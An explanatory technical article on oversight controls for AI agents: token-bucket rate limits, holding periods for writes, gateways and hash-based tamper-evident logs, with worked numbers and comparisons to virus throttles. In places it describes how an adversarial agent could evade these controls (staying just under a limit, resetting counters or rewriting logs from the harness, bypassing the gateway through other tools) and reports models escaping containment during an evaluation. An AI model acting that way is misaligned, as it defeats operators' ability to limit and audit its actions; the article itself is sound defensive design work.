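# Rate limits, delayed writes and tamper-evident logs for AI agents

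## What the three controls do and where they sit

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools. It might look up a customer, change an address and send a confirmation email, all in a few seconds and often with nobody watching. That speed is most of the appeal, but it also means a mistake can spread through thousands of records before anyone notices. Three controls address this problem. A rate limit caps how often the agent may act. A delayed write holds a change for a period before it takes effect. A tamper-evident log records what the agent did in a form that makes later alteration detectable.

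### Agents, harnesses and writes

A language model only produces text. It predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), adds that to its input and repeats. As Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich explain in *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026), text turns into action when the model emits a tool call, a request in a prescribed format that names a tool and its arguments. An ordinary program then runs the tool and appends the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next request. The model itself never runs anything, as Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude states in *How tool use works*. The loop normally ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another request. Willison (2025) summarizes the idea in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

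The harness, the program on the other side of this exchange, assembles the model's input, sends it to the model (usually on the provider's servers) and carries out the tool calls. It usually writes the record of the run as well. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, log every session by default.

A write is any action that changes something outside the agent, such as an edit, a deletion, a payment or a message. The number of tool calls is a poor measure of the number of writes, because some calls only read and a single call may set off many actions. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) measured ten agent frameworks on the same coding tasks. In one of them, SWE-agent, about two thirds of the tool calls were for commands that search or display files. Another, MetaGPT, launched about 117 programs per tool call, while CAMEL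 launched 3. An operator who wants to limit changes should therefore count them where they take effect.

### Why activity comes in bursts

Nothing happens to the outside world while the model works out its next step, and then the tool calls arrive. In Hong's measurements, waiting for the model took roughly 47% to 78% of the run time, depending on the framework, and running tools took 22% to 43%. Real deployments have longer gaps between calls because people pause too. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports production traces of 35,037 coding sessions over 24 hours. The median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime, and most idle gaps lasted between 1 and 10 minutes.

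The amount of work per request is just as uneven. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected 4,265 coding sessions from 43 developers. A user's request led to 10.8 tool calls on average, but the median was 2 and the 99th percentile was 113. Most of those calls came one at a time, at about 1.2 per model step, so a long request doesn't necessarily produce a burst.

Dense bursts of tool calls come from two features that remove the model step between calls. By default, Claude can request several tool calls in one turn, and Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* says developers can run them at the same time. The model can also write a script that makes the calls. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes scripts that make 20 or more tool calls with no model step in between, when each step would have added hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. A script that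 loops over 40 customer records can make 40 writes about as fast as the database accepts them.

### The agent in the worked examples

All the worked numbers from here on describe one invented agent that edits customer records. It takes one task every 5 minutes, and each task involves up to 40 writes within 20 seconds, so it averages at most 8 writes a minute. When it gets stuck in a loop, it makes 5 writes a second. A person stops it 15 minutes after the trouble starts, including the time to notice, work out what is wrong and press the button.

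| | Normal work, at most | Stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per second during activity | 2 | 5 |
| Writes per minute, on average | 8 | 300 |
| Writes in 15 minutes | 120 | 4,500 |

Simple rules work badly because the loop differs from normal work mainly in that it doesn't stop. It is only two and a half times as fast as a normal burst. A rule that spaces writes evenly at 8 a minute would stretch a 20-second task to about 5 minutes. A rule that allows 2 writes a second, the pace of a normal burst, would let the loop make 1,800 writes before the person arrived. A usable limit has to allow the burst of 40 writes and still keep the longer-run average low.

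### What each control does

The rate limit caps how much an agent can do per unit of time. It does not undo anything the agent has done, and it does not stop an agent that stays within the limit.

While a write is delayed, a person or a monitoring program can cancel it, which is much easier than repairing the damage later. An email, for example, can't be unsent. The delay only helps if someone checks the write before the wait ends. The benefit also depends on the rate limit, because without one the looping agent would leave a reviewer with 4,500 waiting writes to sort through, a few of them possibly legitimate.

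The log preserves evidence. It doesn't directly prevent anything, but without it nobody can establish which customer records the agent touched or what to restore. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs among the main kinds of information investigators need, along with system documentation, system access, and details of the agent's tools.

None of the three controls checks whether an action is correct. Suppose an agent saves one customer's address to another customer's record. This single write is far below any rate limit, it goes through after its delay because nobody has a reason to review it, and the log records it accurately. Catching the error takes another safeguard, such as a permission rule, a check against a second source or an attentive reviewer. A rate limit can also cause errors. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a support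 agent that falls back on generic advice when a rate limit keeps it from looking up the customer's order history.

### Runaway and adversarial agents

A runaway agent repeats or multiplies actions by mistake, without intending to get round the controls. For example, if a refund request times out even though the refund went through, the agent may try again and refund the customer twice. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for giving agents controlled access to business software, classes such retries and duplicate effects as benign failure. "Benign" refers to the intent, and these failures can still be expensive. One accounting agent, discussed later, cost about $50,000.

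An adversarial agent adapts its behaviour to the controls, either on its own or under an attacker's direction. Attackers often direct an agent through prompt injection, planting text in an email or web page that the model follows as if it were an instruction. But an agent can also be adversarial without an outside attacker. In a 2026 commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, discusses models that escaped containment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation ran with reduced safeguards, and Karliner does not present it as a typical business deployment.

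The same settings perform very differently against the two. The invented agent in its loop keeps hitting the limit, so the repeated refusals are easy to see. An adversarial agent that has worked out a limit of 8 writes a minute can make 7 a minute all day, a total of 10,080 writes, without ever triggering it.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a problem came from an agent's own error, such as misunderstanding a request, or from outside conditions, such as a prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues draw this distinction and point to the model's written reasoning as useful evidence, but operators may not have it. In the Claude Code and Codex logs behind TraceLab, the reasoning text was encrypted, so only the calls, their results and the visible messages can be examined.

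### Why the controls belong in a gateway

The harness is a weak place to put the three controls against a runaway agent, even though tool calls already pass through it. The fault may lie in the harness itself, for instance in its retry code, and a counter inside a faulty program is unreliable. If an operator runs several copies of the agent, separate counters also don't limit the combined total. The harness is even weaker against an adversarial agent, which may be able to reset the counter, shorten the delay or rewrite the log if it can run commands or edit files on the same machine. Asking the model in its instructions to stay under 8 writes a minute is weaker again. Karliner rightly distinguishes a policy that the agent is expected to follow from a control that prevents it from acting.

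A gateway is a separate process through which every action of the agent must pass, ideally on a machine for which the agent holds no credentials. It can't check actions that bypass it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a preprint that presents one such gateway, tested it with two agent harnesses whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action, so the gateway received no request to check. The operator of the invented agent therefore has to close the other routes to the customer database, which in practice means removing overlapping tools and giving the database password only to the gateway.

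The gateway adds little delay. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds of added decision time per call. The main drawback is that everyone has to trust the gateway. Kodathala concedes that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's machine defeats the design, and OpenPort likewise offers no guarantee against a malicious administrator.

### The path of one write

Suppose the invented agent requests a new phone number for one customer. The request goes through six steps.

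1. Identify the agent. The gateway checks a credential that belongs to this agent, so that the write counts against the right limit and the log names the right party. Kodathala's gateway also ties each call to the latest signed message from a human user, and it does not accept the harness's word for who that user is.
2. Check the limit. The gateway looks up how much the agent has done recently. If there is room, the write proceeds. If there isn't, the gateway delays or refuses it and logs that decision, because a pattern of refused attempts is often the earliest sign of trouble.
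3. Log the intent. Before anything changes, the gateway records the agent, the tool, the customer record and the new number.
4. Hold. The gateway has accepted the write but not applied it. It waits for a fixed time, the holding period, during which someone can cancel it.
5. Apply. The gateway makes the change in the database, using credentials that the agent never sees.
6. Log the outcome. A second entry states whether the write succeeded, failed or was cancelled, and refers back to the entry for the intent.

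The gateway logs twice in case of a crash. If it logged only after applying the change, a crash between those two steps would leave a new phone number in the database and no record of where it came from. If it logs the intent first, the same crash leaves an entry without an outcome, and an investigator can check the database to see whether the change was applied.

Existing designs vary these steps. By default, OpenPort turns a write into a draft that a person must approve, whereas a write in a holding period goes ahead when the period ends unless someone objects. Kodathala's gateway by default returns only a verdict, allow or deny, and leaves the harness to carry out the action. This makes the gateway easier to add to an existing agent, but it has to rely on the harness to report the outcome. To hold a write and record its result independently, the gateway has to perform the write itself.

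### What a hash function does

The entries from steps 3 and 6 are only useful as evidence if people can tell whether anyone has changed them since. The basic tool for this is a hash function, which computes a short string of fixed length from any sequence of bytes, whether one word or a year of log entries. The same input always gives the same output, but a tiny change in the input produces an output that looks unrelated. SHA-256, the function in Kodathala's gateway, produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello".

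Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 output, so the output for a log entry, called its content hash, works as a fingerprint of that entry. An investigator who has the original hash can recompute the hash from the current entry. If the two differ, the entry has changed, even if only by one digit of a phone number. The comparison does not show what the digit used to be or who changed it.

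A hash depends on the exact bytes of the data, so even an extra space changes it. OpenPort and Kodathala's gateway therefore both put data into a standard layout before hashing it. Computing a hash requires no secret, so someone who can edit a log entry can also compute a new hash for it. If that person can also overwrite the stored hash, it is very weak evidence that the entry is unchanged.

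## Setting a token-bucket limit

A token bucket allows short bursts of activity but limits the average rate. The bucket holds permits. Each action uses at least one, and new permits arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. Engineers usually call the permits tokens, but these are unrelated to the text tokens that a language model reads. The operator sets the capacity b, the most permits the bucket can hold, and the refill rate r. The invented agent will get a bucket that holds 40 permits and refills at 10 a minute.

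### How the bucket works

For each bucket, the gateway stores the level (the number of permits left after the last request) and the time of the last refill. It calculates the refill when the next request comes in, so it doesn't need a background program to add permits. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) gives pseudocode for this calculation, which has four main steps.

1. Work out how much time has passed since the last refill.
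2. Multiply that time by r and add the result to the level. If the level now exceeds b, set it to b.
3. Store the current time as the time of the last refill.
4. Compare the level with the cost of the action. If there are enough permits, subtract the cost and let the action through. Otherwise leave the level alone, and delay or refuse the action.

Suppose the bucket holds 3 permits at noon and the agent requests a write 30 seconds later. The bucket has gained 5 permits by then, so it holds 8, and the write uses one, leaving 7.

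In any window of length t, the agent can get at most b + r·t actions through, however it times its requests. The bucket holds at most b permits at the start of the window and gains at most r·t more during it. Each action spends at least one permit and the level can't go below zero, so the number of actions can't exceed the number of permits.

In *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols*, von Hippel (2025) proves the key step in this argument for buckets that meter network traffic. Between one refill and the next, a bucket never releases more than it held just after the first. His buckets refill at clock ticks, which makes the bound slightly looser. If 10 permits arrive together once a minute, a window of 14 and a half minutes can contain 15 refills, so 190 writes could pass instead of 185. Continuous refill avoids this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI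 systems in use, lists it as Anthropic's method for its own limits.

The bound also holds only if the bucket's level survives a restart. Guan's code starts every new bucket full, whereas von Hippel's model starts with an empty one. If the gateway loses the level and starts full, each restart gives the agent up to 40 extra writes, which matters if the runaway agent keeps crashing the gateway. Starting empty is safer, but the first large task then waits up to 4 minutes. Saving both stored values to disk lets the gateway restore the level instead.

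### Fixed windows, sliding windows and leaky buckets

A fixed window is the simplest alternative. The gateway allows a set number of actions in each clock interval, say 50 writes per 5 minutes, and restarts the count from zero when the interval ends. Its weakness is that an agent can exceed the limit around a reset. If the agent gets stuck 10 seconds before the reset, it makes 50 writes before the reset and 50 more in the 10 seconds after it, for a total of 100 writes in 20 seconds, twice the limit.

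A sliding window removes the boundary. The gateway stores the time of every recent write and, at each request, counts those from the last 5 minutes. The looping agent makes 50 writes in 10 seconds and then must wait until the oldest of them is 5 minutes old. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler of this kind for agents that share one model provider's limits. A rule's name can be wrong, so anyone judging a limiter should read its formula. OpenPort, the specification by Zhu and colleagues, presents its rule as a fixed window, but its formula counts the requests in the interval just before each new one, which is a sliding window.

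Engineers use the name "leaky bucket" for two designs. One is a counter that goes up with each action, drains at rate r and blocks actions when it is full. It mirrors a token bucket and makes the same decisions. The other is a queue that releases actions at an even pace. At 10 a minute, it would stretch the invented agent's 20-second task to almost 4 minutes.

| Limiter | Normal task of 40 writes | Most writes in 20 seconds | Loop, writes in 15 minutes |
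|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, 40 permits, 10 a minute | No wait | 43 | 190 |
| Fixed window, 50 per 5 minutes | No wait | 100 | Up to 200 |
| Sliding window, 50 per 5 minutes | No wait | 50 | 150 |
| Leaky queue, 10 a minute | Almost 4 minutes | 4 | About 150 |

The sliding window does better than the token bucket in the last column, but the comparison slightly favors it because its damage grows in steps of 50. If the person arrives 10 seconds after the 15-minute mark, the total is already 200, against 191 for the token bucket. The sliding window also handles irregular work less well. If a task starts 4 minutes after the previous one, only 10 of its writes go through before it has to wait for nearly a minute, whereas the token bucket has refilled by then. However, the token bucket can pass 90 writes in 5 minutes, its full capacity plus the refill, so it doesn't fully avoid the doubling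 problem, though it does spread out the second half of the writes.

Guan prefers the sliding window for its precision, although it can need much more memory. It stores 8 bytes for every action in the window, while a token bucket stores 16 bytes in total. For a million users with a limit of 100 each, he calculates 800 megabytes for sliding windows and 16 megabytes for token buckets. An operator with a few agents can ignore the difference, since 50 timestamps take up only 400 bytes. Either limiter would work for the hypothetical agent, but the token bucket has a simpler formula for damage and lets the operator adjust the burst and the average separately.

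### What to count

A limiter bounds only what it counts. Requests to the model are the easiest thing to count, and model providers already count them. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic caps requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each organization. OpenAI has six such caps, including requests per minute and tokens per day, and refuses any request that exceeds one of them. The operator can't treat these caps as a safety setting. A third party owns them, as *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) points out, and they don't limit how much damage each request can do, since a single model request can produce a script that changes 40 customer records.

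A limit on model tokens has the same gap, because running a tool may use no model tokens. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a gateway that protects operators against attacks that run up an agent's token bill, and the gateway therefore limits the number, duration and output size of tool calls separately. A limit on the number of actions in progress at once, which Guan recommends for file uploads and other slow operations, wouldn't catch the invented loop either, because the loop can make its 5 writes per second one at a time.

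For the invented agent, the gateway should count writes, and perhaps distinct targets too. A loop that makes 190 writes damages 190 records if each write changes a different customer, but only one if it keeps changing the same customer's phone number. The gateway can keep a list of recently changed customers and take a token from a second bucket only when a write changes a customer who isn't on the list. It still needs the first count, because 190 refunds to the same customer would count as one target.

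When an agent makes payments, each permit can stand for a dollar, so the agent can pay out at most b + r·t dollars in time t. The capacity b also caps any single payment, because a larger one can never go through. The operator may not want that, and it is often clearer to set the two limits separately. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that checks an agent's tool calls against limits for the task. It distinguishes a limit on one action, such as $200 per transfer, from a limit on the total, such as three emails.

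Actions also differ in how much harm they do. If a deletion takes 10 permits and an ordinary edit takes 1, the looping agent can make at most 19 deletions in 15 minutes, 4 of them at once and then one a minute. But a normal task with 39 edits and one deletion then needs 49 permits, so the operator has to raise b to 49 or let that task wait. Guan allows some actions to take more permits than others but gives no rule for setting the number. It seems reasonable to start with how hard an action is to undo, so that sending an email, which nobody can take back, uses more permits than changing a phone number, which staff can restore from the log in seconds.

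Sometimes the gateway can't tell how many permits an action needs until the action has run. For model calls, Chen and colleagues reserve the most a call could use, send it, and then return what it didn't use. The same method would work for a bulk update when nobody knows in advance how many customers match the search. The gateway reserves a permit for every record the update could touch, and if that is more than the bucket can hold, the update doesn't run.

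### Choosing the capacity and the refill rate

A token-bucket limit should be based on measurements of normal work, but averages can mislead. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected for TraceLab, the average tool call took 16.8 seconds, which suggests fewer than 4 calls a minute. But 70% of Claude's calls finished in under a second, and the 4.9% that ran for more than a minute took up 92% of the total time.

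Limits designed for human users don't suit agents. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites records in which the median gap between an agent's requests to the model was close to zero, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for people. The agent sends its next request as soon as it has the previous result.

*Held While Waiting* (2026) reports median times of 4.23 seconds for a model call and 0.97 seconds for a tool call. At that speed, an agent that decides on each call separately would make about a dozen calls a minute. The figures come from one small model and two public web addresses that stood in for tools, and the paper adds that deployed agents wait less. Still, the figures suggest that 5 writes a second come from a script, parallel calls or retry code, and hardly ever from a model that considers each write.

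The operator should therefore measure the largest bursts in normal work. For each of a range of window lengths t, from a few seconds to an hour, this means finding N(t), the highest number of writes in any window of that length. If the bucket starts full and N(t) is at most b + r·t for every t, normal work never has to wait. The same expression, b + r·t, limits how many wrong writes can get through in time t, so raising b or r to reduce waiting also raises that limit.

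The short windows mostly determine b. The invented agent makes up to 40 writes in a task, and a script could send them almost at once, so b has to be 40. The long windows determine r. The agent averages at most 8 writes a minute, so r can't be lower than 8. At 8 a minute, the bucket needs the full 5 minutes between tasks to refill, and a task that starts a minute early has only 32 permits. At 10 a minute, the bucket refills in 4 minutes, so a task can start a minute early and still have all 40.

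The last step is to check how many writes the agent could make before someone stops it, b + r·T, where T is the time people need to react. When the agent gets stuck in its loop, it uses 5 permits a second and gains one every 6 seconds, so the bucket is empty after about 8 seconds. After that, one write gets through every 6 seconds. By the time the person stops the agent, 15 minutes after the loop began, it has made 40 + 10 × 15 = 190 writes, instead of the 4,500 it would have made without the limit.

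Of those 190 writes, 150 come from the refill while people are reacting, so the estimate of T needs as much care as the other two numbers. An operator can measure T with an unannounced drill. If the loop starts at night and nobody looks for 8 hours, the bound rises to 4,840 writes, more than the unlimited loop makes in 15 minutes. An agent that runs unattended therefore also needs a cap on its total writes.

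The formula also helps in choosing which setting to raise when normal work needs a higher limit. With a reaction time of 15 minutes, one more permit of capacity allows one more wrong write, but one more permit a minute allows 15. Suppose two tasks occasionally arrive back to back, with 80 writes in 40 seconds. Raising b to 80 covers them and brings the damage bound to 230. Raising r alone would require 60 permits a minute and bring the bound to 940. It is usually better to keep r close to the average rate and leave the extra room in b.

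### When no setting is good enough

Now suppose that the company can tolerate only 100 wrong writes, perhaps because its staff can't repair more than that in a day. With b = 40 and a reaction time of 15 minutes, r can be at most 4 writes a minute, but the agent needs 8. It would fall another 240 writes behind every hour until someone switched the limit off.

A smaller bucket doesn't solve this. Even at r = 8, the minimum, the refill alone allows 120 writes in 15 minutes. The agent makes that many legitimate writes in the same time, and a rate limiter applies equally to right and wrong writes. If the tolerable number of wrong writes is smaller than the number of writes the agent normally makes during the reaction time, no rate limit can keep wrong writes within that number without slowing normal work.

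The operator can either give the agent less to do or react faster. With one task every 10 minutes, r = 4 is just enough. At r = 10, a reaction time of 6 minutes limits the damage to 100 writes.

A good alarm would help with that, but the usual threshold doesn't suit a small bucket. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a company's gateway for model traffic, gives a typical pattern of an email when 90% of an allowance is used and a block at 100%. A normal 40-write task leaves about 3 of the invented agent's 40 permits, so an alarm at 90% would go off at every large task and people would soon ignore it. A bucket that stays empty is a much clearer sign of a loop. One minute after a normal task, the bucket holds about 13 permits, whereas the loop keeps it below one. If the gateway raises the alarm after the bucket has been below one permit for a minute, the person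 has 5 minutes left to stop the agent.

### Limits per tool, per agent and per owner

With a single bucket per agent, a refund counts the same as a change of address, and each added agent raises the total number of writes allowed. Operators therefore usually need several buckets, and a write can proceed only if all of them have permits available.

A separate bucket for each tool lets the operator set stricter limits where mistakes do the most harm. If the refund tool's bucket holds 5 permits and gains one a minute, the agent can issue at most 20 refunds in 15 minutes. The agent also needs a bucket shared by all its tools, because otherwise an agent with eight tools could use up eight allowances.

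The owner's bucket covers all the agents that one person or department runs. If ten copies of the invented agent get stuck at once, each stays within its own limit, but together they make 1,900 writes. An owner who normally runs two copies could have a shared bucket of 80 permits that refills at 20 a minute, which caps the total at 380 writes however many copies start. The individual limits are still needed because, without them, one looping copy could take all the shared permits and block the other.

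OpenPort requires a separate limit for each combination of credential and network address, so someone who uses the same key from five addresses gets five allowances. Zhu and colleagues also recommend, but do not require, limits per application, per customer organization, per tool and per type of request. The limit per application prevents this multiplication of allowances, including when an application holds several keys.

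The gateway should check every bucket before it subtracts from any of them. Otherwise, a write that the last bucket blocks will already have used permits from the others. When the gateway checks first, the most restrictive bucket sets the bound. Von Hippel proves a related result for two buckets in a row. Any output the pair allows could also come from a single bucket with the second's capacity and refill rate, so adding a bucket in front never loosens the second bucket's limit.

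When several copies of the gateway share a bucket, two of them may both read that one permit is left and both let a write through. Guan prevents this by running the whole check as one script inside the database that stores the counts, so no other request can run between its steps. He also keeps the limiter available when parts of that database fail, even if some counts are then out of date. This is sensible for web traffic but harder to justify for an agent that edits customer records, because a pause of a few minutes usually does less harm than a second set of 40 wrong writes.

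When there are several limits, people also need to know which one stopped a write. Every response from the gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* includes the scope of the limit that applies, how much of it is used up, and when it resets.

### What published limits rest on

The best-supported numbers come from records of normal runs. Du and colleagues group past requests by similar task. For each group, they count the tool calls, writes and model tokens used in harmless runs, and by default set each threshold at the 95th percentile. These thresholds apply to task totals, not rates, but an operator can set a burst limit the same way.

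The choice of percentile seems to have mattered little in their tests. Moving the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 80th or to the highest recorded value changed the share of successful attacks by less than one percentage point. But this is limited evidence, because the other controls had already stopped most attacks. On one of the two test sets, AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in 53.7% of runs without any defence, in 5.9% with rules taken from the user's request and a list of allowed tools, and in 1.4% once the thresholds were added. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell from 63.6% to 57.3% with the thresholds. On the other test set, the thresholds did not change the share of successful attacks.

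The 95th percentile would be too low for a limit that only blocks calls. The invented agent handles 288 tasks a day, and about 14 of them would hit the limit. Hitting the limit has milder consequences in RATION, which holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half to avoid interrupting again straight away. A token bucket is better sized to cover the largest normal burst.

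Chen and colleagues also calibrate on harmless runs. They compute a safety margin from tasks that they left out of the first estimate. Their formula needs at least 19 of these tasks for a 95% level and at least 99 for a 99% level. The invented agent completes 99 tasks in about 8 hours. They warn that the margin is empirical and carries no statistical guarantee for new tasks.

Anyone who measures bursts should not count an interrupted run as a small one. An existing limit cuts off the largest bursts, so the records make the limit look more generous than it is. For example, *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with restricted tools, caps each model response at 1,024 tokens and reports that 99% of responses in successful runs stayed within 476. But a response that hits the cap ends the run, so the successful runs can't include one. The benchmark deals with this by also testing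 much higher caps. An operator can do a similar check by running the new limiter for a week in a mode that only records what it would have blocked.

The same benchmark caps tool calls at two more than the minimum needed to solve the task. Its designers can set such a tight limit only because they know the minimum for every task, which hardly any operator knows.

Other published numbers are conventions. OpenPort's reference software allows 240 requests in 60 seconds, without a stated reason for the figure. One of OpenPort's stated aims is to slow down someone who copies data with a stolen key, and the limit may be low enough for that. The same limit on the invented agent's writes would let the loop make 3,600 of its 4,500 writes. *Beyond Training* lists Anthropic's limits for its Managed Agents service as 300 requests a minute to create things and 600 to read them. The loop makes 300 writes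 a minute, so copying the limit on create requests wouldn't slow it down at all.

The worked example also relies partly on convention. An operator can measure the 40 writes, the average of 8 a minute and the 15 minutes. Raising the rate from 8 to 10 a minute is a judgement about how irregular the work will be, and it adds 30 writes to the damage bound. Requiring 10 permits for a deletion is also a judgement.

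## Delaying or refusing what exceeds the limit

When the bucket is empty, the gateway can hold the next write in a queue until a permit arrives, or it can return an error and leave the agent to try again. The wait in the queue, called the throttle delay, only spaces writes out, while the holding period gives people time to cancel them. Delay and refusal let the same number of writes through (190 in 15 minutes for the invented agent's loop), but they differ in what happens to legitimate work that exceeds the limit and in how agents respond.

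### A legitimate task that exceeds the limit

Suppose the invented agent gets an unusually large task that requires 60 writes in 20 seconds. The bucket starts with 40 permits and gains 3 during the task, so 43 writes go through in that time. If the gateway delays the other 17, they go through one at a time, 6 seconds apart. The last one takes effect 2 minutes after the task began, about 100 seconds late, and the agent receives no error.

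If the gateway refuses the 17 writes, retry code has to complete them, and ordinary retry code can stop too soon. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, retries a failed tool call three times, after waits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds. With those settings, the last retry would come 27 seconds after the start of the task. The bucket would have supplied only 44 permits by then, so at least 16 of the 60 writes would still be missing. EffGen then returns the error to the model, which may try other tools. That makes sense when a tool is broken, but after a rate limit it encourages the agent to bypass the control.

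Refusal can also change the order of writes. Suppose the agent enters a wrong phone number and corrects it a moment later. If the gateway refuses the first write and accepts the correction, a retry of the first write replaces the correct number with the wrong one. A queue that releases writes in the order they arrived avoids this.

Some agents stop working when they hit an error. *HiveMind*, which describes a scheduler for agents that share a model provider's limits, reports a run in which 11 coding agents started at the same time and three failed from connection errors, after using about 45,000 model tokens each. It then describes a proxy built after that run, a program between the agents and the provider that delays requests and retries failed ones itself. In tests with 10 or more agents and a simulated provider, 72% to 100% of the agents failed without the proxy and 0% to 18% failed with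 it. The runs took longer with the proxy, mainly because the agents kept running long enough to do the work.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for a well-built agent, because the simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so errors did about as much harm as they could. The samples were also small. In the scenario modelled on the original incident, the complete system lost 18% of its agents in one test and none in a second. Still, the second test suggests that the proxy's retries helped, since 7 of 11 agents failed with retries switched off. With only a cap on simultaneous requests, 9 of 11 failed.

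Agents that retry separately can also make congestion worse. If ten agents hit the limit together and wait the same length of time, their retries arrive together and hit it again, a problem known as a thundering herd. HiveMind avoids this by sending all retries through one queue.

### The virus throttle

The idea of slowing suspicious activity instead of blocking it comes from work on computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. A worm contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. In *Throttling Viruses*, Williamson (2002) observed that an uninfected machine contacts new machines slowly and often returns to ones it has contacted recently. His virus throttle therefore limits only contacts with new machines. He later proposed a version for email, where a virus sends far more messages than a person does, and to different addresses.

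*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working version. The program keeps a list of five machines that the computer has recently contacted and lets connections to them through immediately. Connections to any other machine join a queue. Once a second, the program releases the connection at the front, along with any others queued for the same machine, and puts that machine on the list in place of the oldest. If the queue reaches 100 connections, the program blocks all further attempts.

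A full queue therefore both raises the alarm and triggers a stop. In tests on an infected machine, the throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm, in 0.25 seconds, after one connection had got out. A slower artificial worm, which tried 20 connections a second, took 5.44 seconds to stop and got 5 connections out. This is close to the calculated time, since a queue that gains 20 entries and loses one each second reaches 100 entries in about 5.3 seconds.

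Throttles worked badly when only some machines had them. On a network of 16 machines without throttles, the Nimda worm infected all of them in just over 20 minutes, and throttles on a quarter or half of the machines didn't slow it down. With throttles on three quarters, the worm reached about half of the machines in the same time. It couldn't spread when every machine had one. An operator who runs several copies of an agent is likely to have the same problem if some of them can reach the database without going through the gateway.

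Twycross and Williamson chose delay because false alarms then do little harm. A legitimate connection that looks suspicious arrives a second or so late, often without anyone noticing. In recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network, they found no false alarms that led to a stop, and the researchers who ran the throttle on their own machines reported no slowdown. Twycross and Williamson call these results preliminary.

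The number of mistakes also depends on what the limiter counts. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) compared several schemes on real traffic and attack traces from a large network. Limits based on DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, made substantially fewer errors than limits based on other traffic statistics.

The throttle separates fast worms from healthy machines quickly because their speeds differ so much. A healthy machine rarely contacts more than one new machine a second, whereas a fast worm tries hundreds. The invented agent's loop is only two and a half times as fast as its normal bursts, so a queue takes much longer to separate the two.

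### Delays that grow with suspicion

A delay can also depend on how unusual the recent behaviour is. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) presents a system called pH that watches system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. Security products could already kill programs and cut connections, but false alarms were so disruptive that few people could use those features widely. Somayaji and Forrest wanted an automatic response that administrators would be willing to leave switched on.

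pH first learns which calls normally occur near each other in a given program, using a window of six calls. It then counts the unusual calls among the last 128. If that count is n, pH delays each call by 2ⁿ times a constant. With the constant from the tests, one unusual call leads to a delay of 0.08 seconds, four lead to 0.64 seconds, and ten to about 41 seconds. The delay applies to every call the program makes, including ordinary ones, until the unusual calls drop out of the last 128.

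The attacks in the tests triggered different amounts of delay. An attacker who used a hidden password in a remote-login program still got in, but over a much slower connection. A second attack on the same program gave the intruder a command line, but each call was delayed by 0.64 seconds. A third attack, through a mail program, made 47 unusual calls in one process, and the resulting delays of at least two hours effectively stopped it.

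pH could also refuse one type of call, the one that starts a new program. This blocked both attacks on the login program but had no effect on the mail attack, which didn't rely on that call. During one of the blocked attacks, the attacker's code kept repeating the refused call in an endless loop. Agents with careless retry code have the same problem.

pH's false alarms did more harm than the virus throttle's. Somayaji and Forrest ran pH on their own computers, where it slowed down small programs such as a clock and a battery display. A delay does little harm only if nothing else is waiting for the delayed program, and pH sometimes delayed the program that controls the screen, which could freeze the user's entire session.

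Doubling delays wouldn't suit a limit that reacts only to volume. If the delay doubled with each waiting write from the invented agent, starting at 6 seconds, a loop that waits for replies would make 47 writes in 15 minutes instead of 190, but the legitimate task of 60 writes would take more than a week. pH can use such a steep penalty because it responds to unusual behaviour, whereas a large task may be unusual only in its size.

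### Two kinds of loop

Suppose the gateway's queue holds 50 writes and the hypothetical agent gets stuck in a loop. The result depends on whether the agent waits for a reply before sending the next write.

If the loop doesn't wait, it keeps sending 5 writes a second. The bucket is empty after about 8 seconds, and the queue then grows by almost 5 writes a second. A queue with L places is full after (b + L) / (a − r) seconds, where a is the number of writes the loop sends per second and r is the refill per second. Here that is 90 / 4.83, or about 19 seconds, and only 43 writes have gone through by then. The legitimate task of 60 writes never has more than 17 waiting, and two normal tasks back to back never have more than 34, so a full queue is good evidence of a fault.

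A loop that waits for each reply never has more than one write in the queue. Once the bucket is empty, it sends a write, waits 6 seconds for the reply and then sends the next. An alarm based on queue length therefore doesn't go off, even though the agent makes all 190 writes.

| | Delay | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate task, 60 writes in 20 seconds | Finishes after 2 minutes | 17 writes fail and need retries |
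| Loop that doesn't wait for replies | Queue of 50 is full after 19 seconds | About 290 refusals a minute |
| Loop that waits for replies | A write every 6 seconds, no queue | About 290 refusals a minute |

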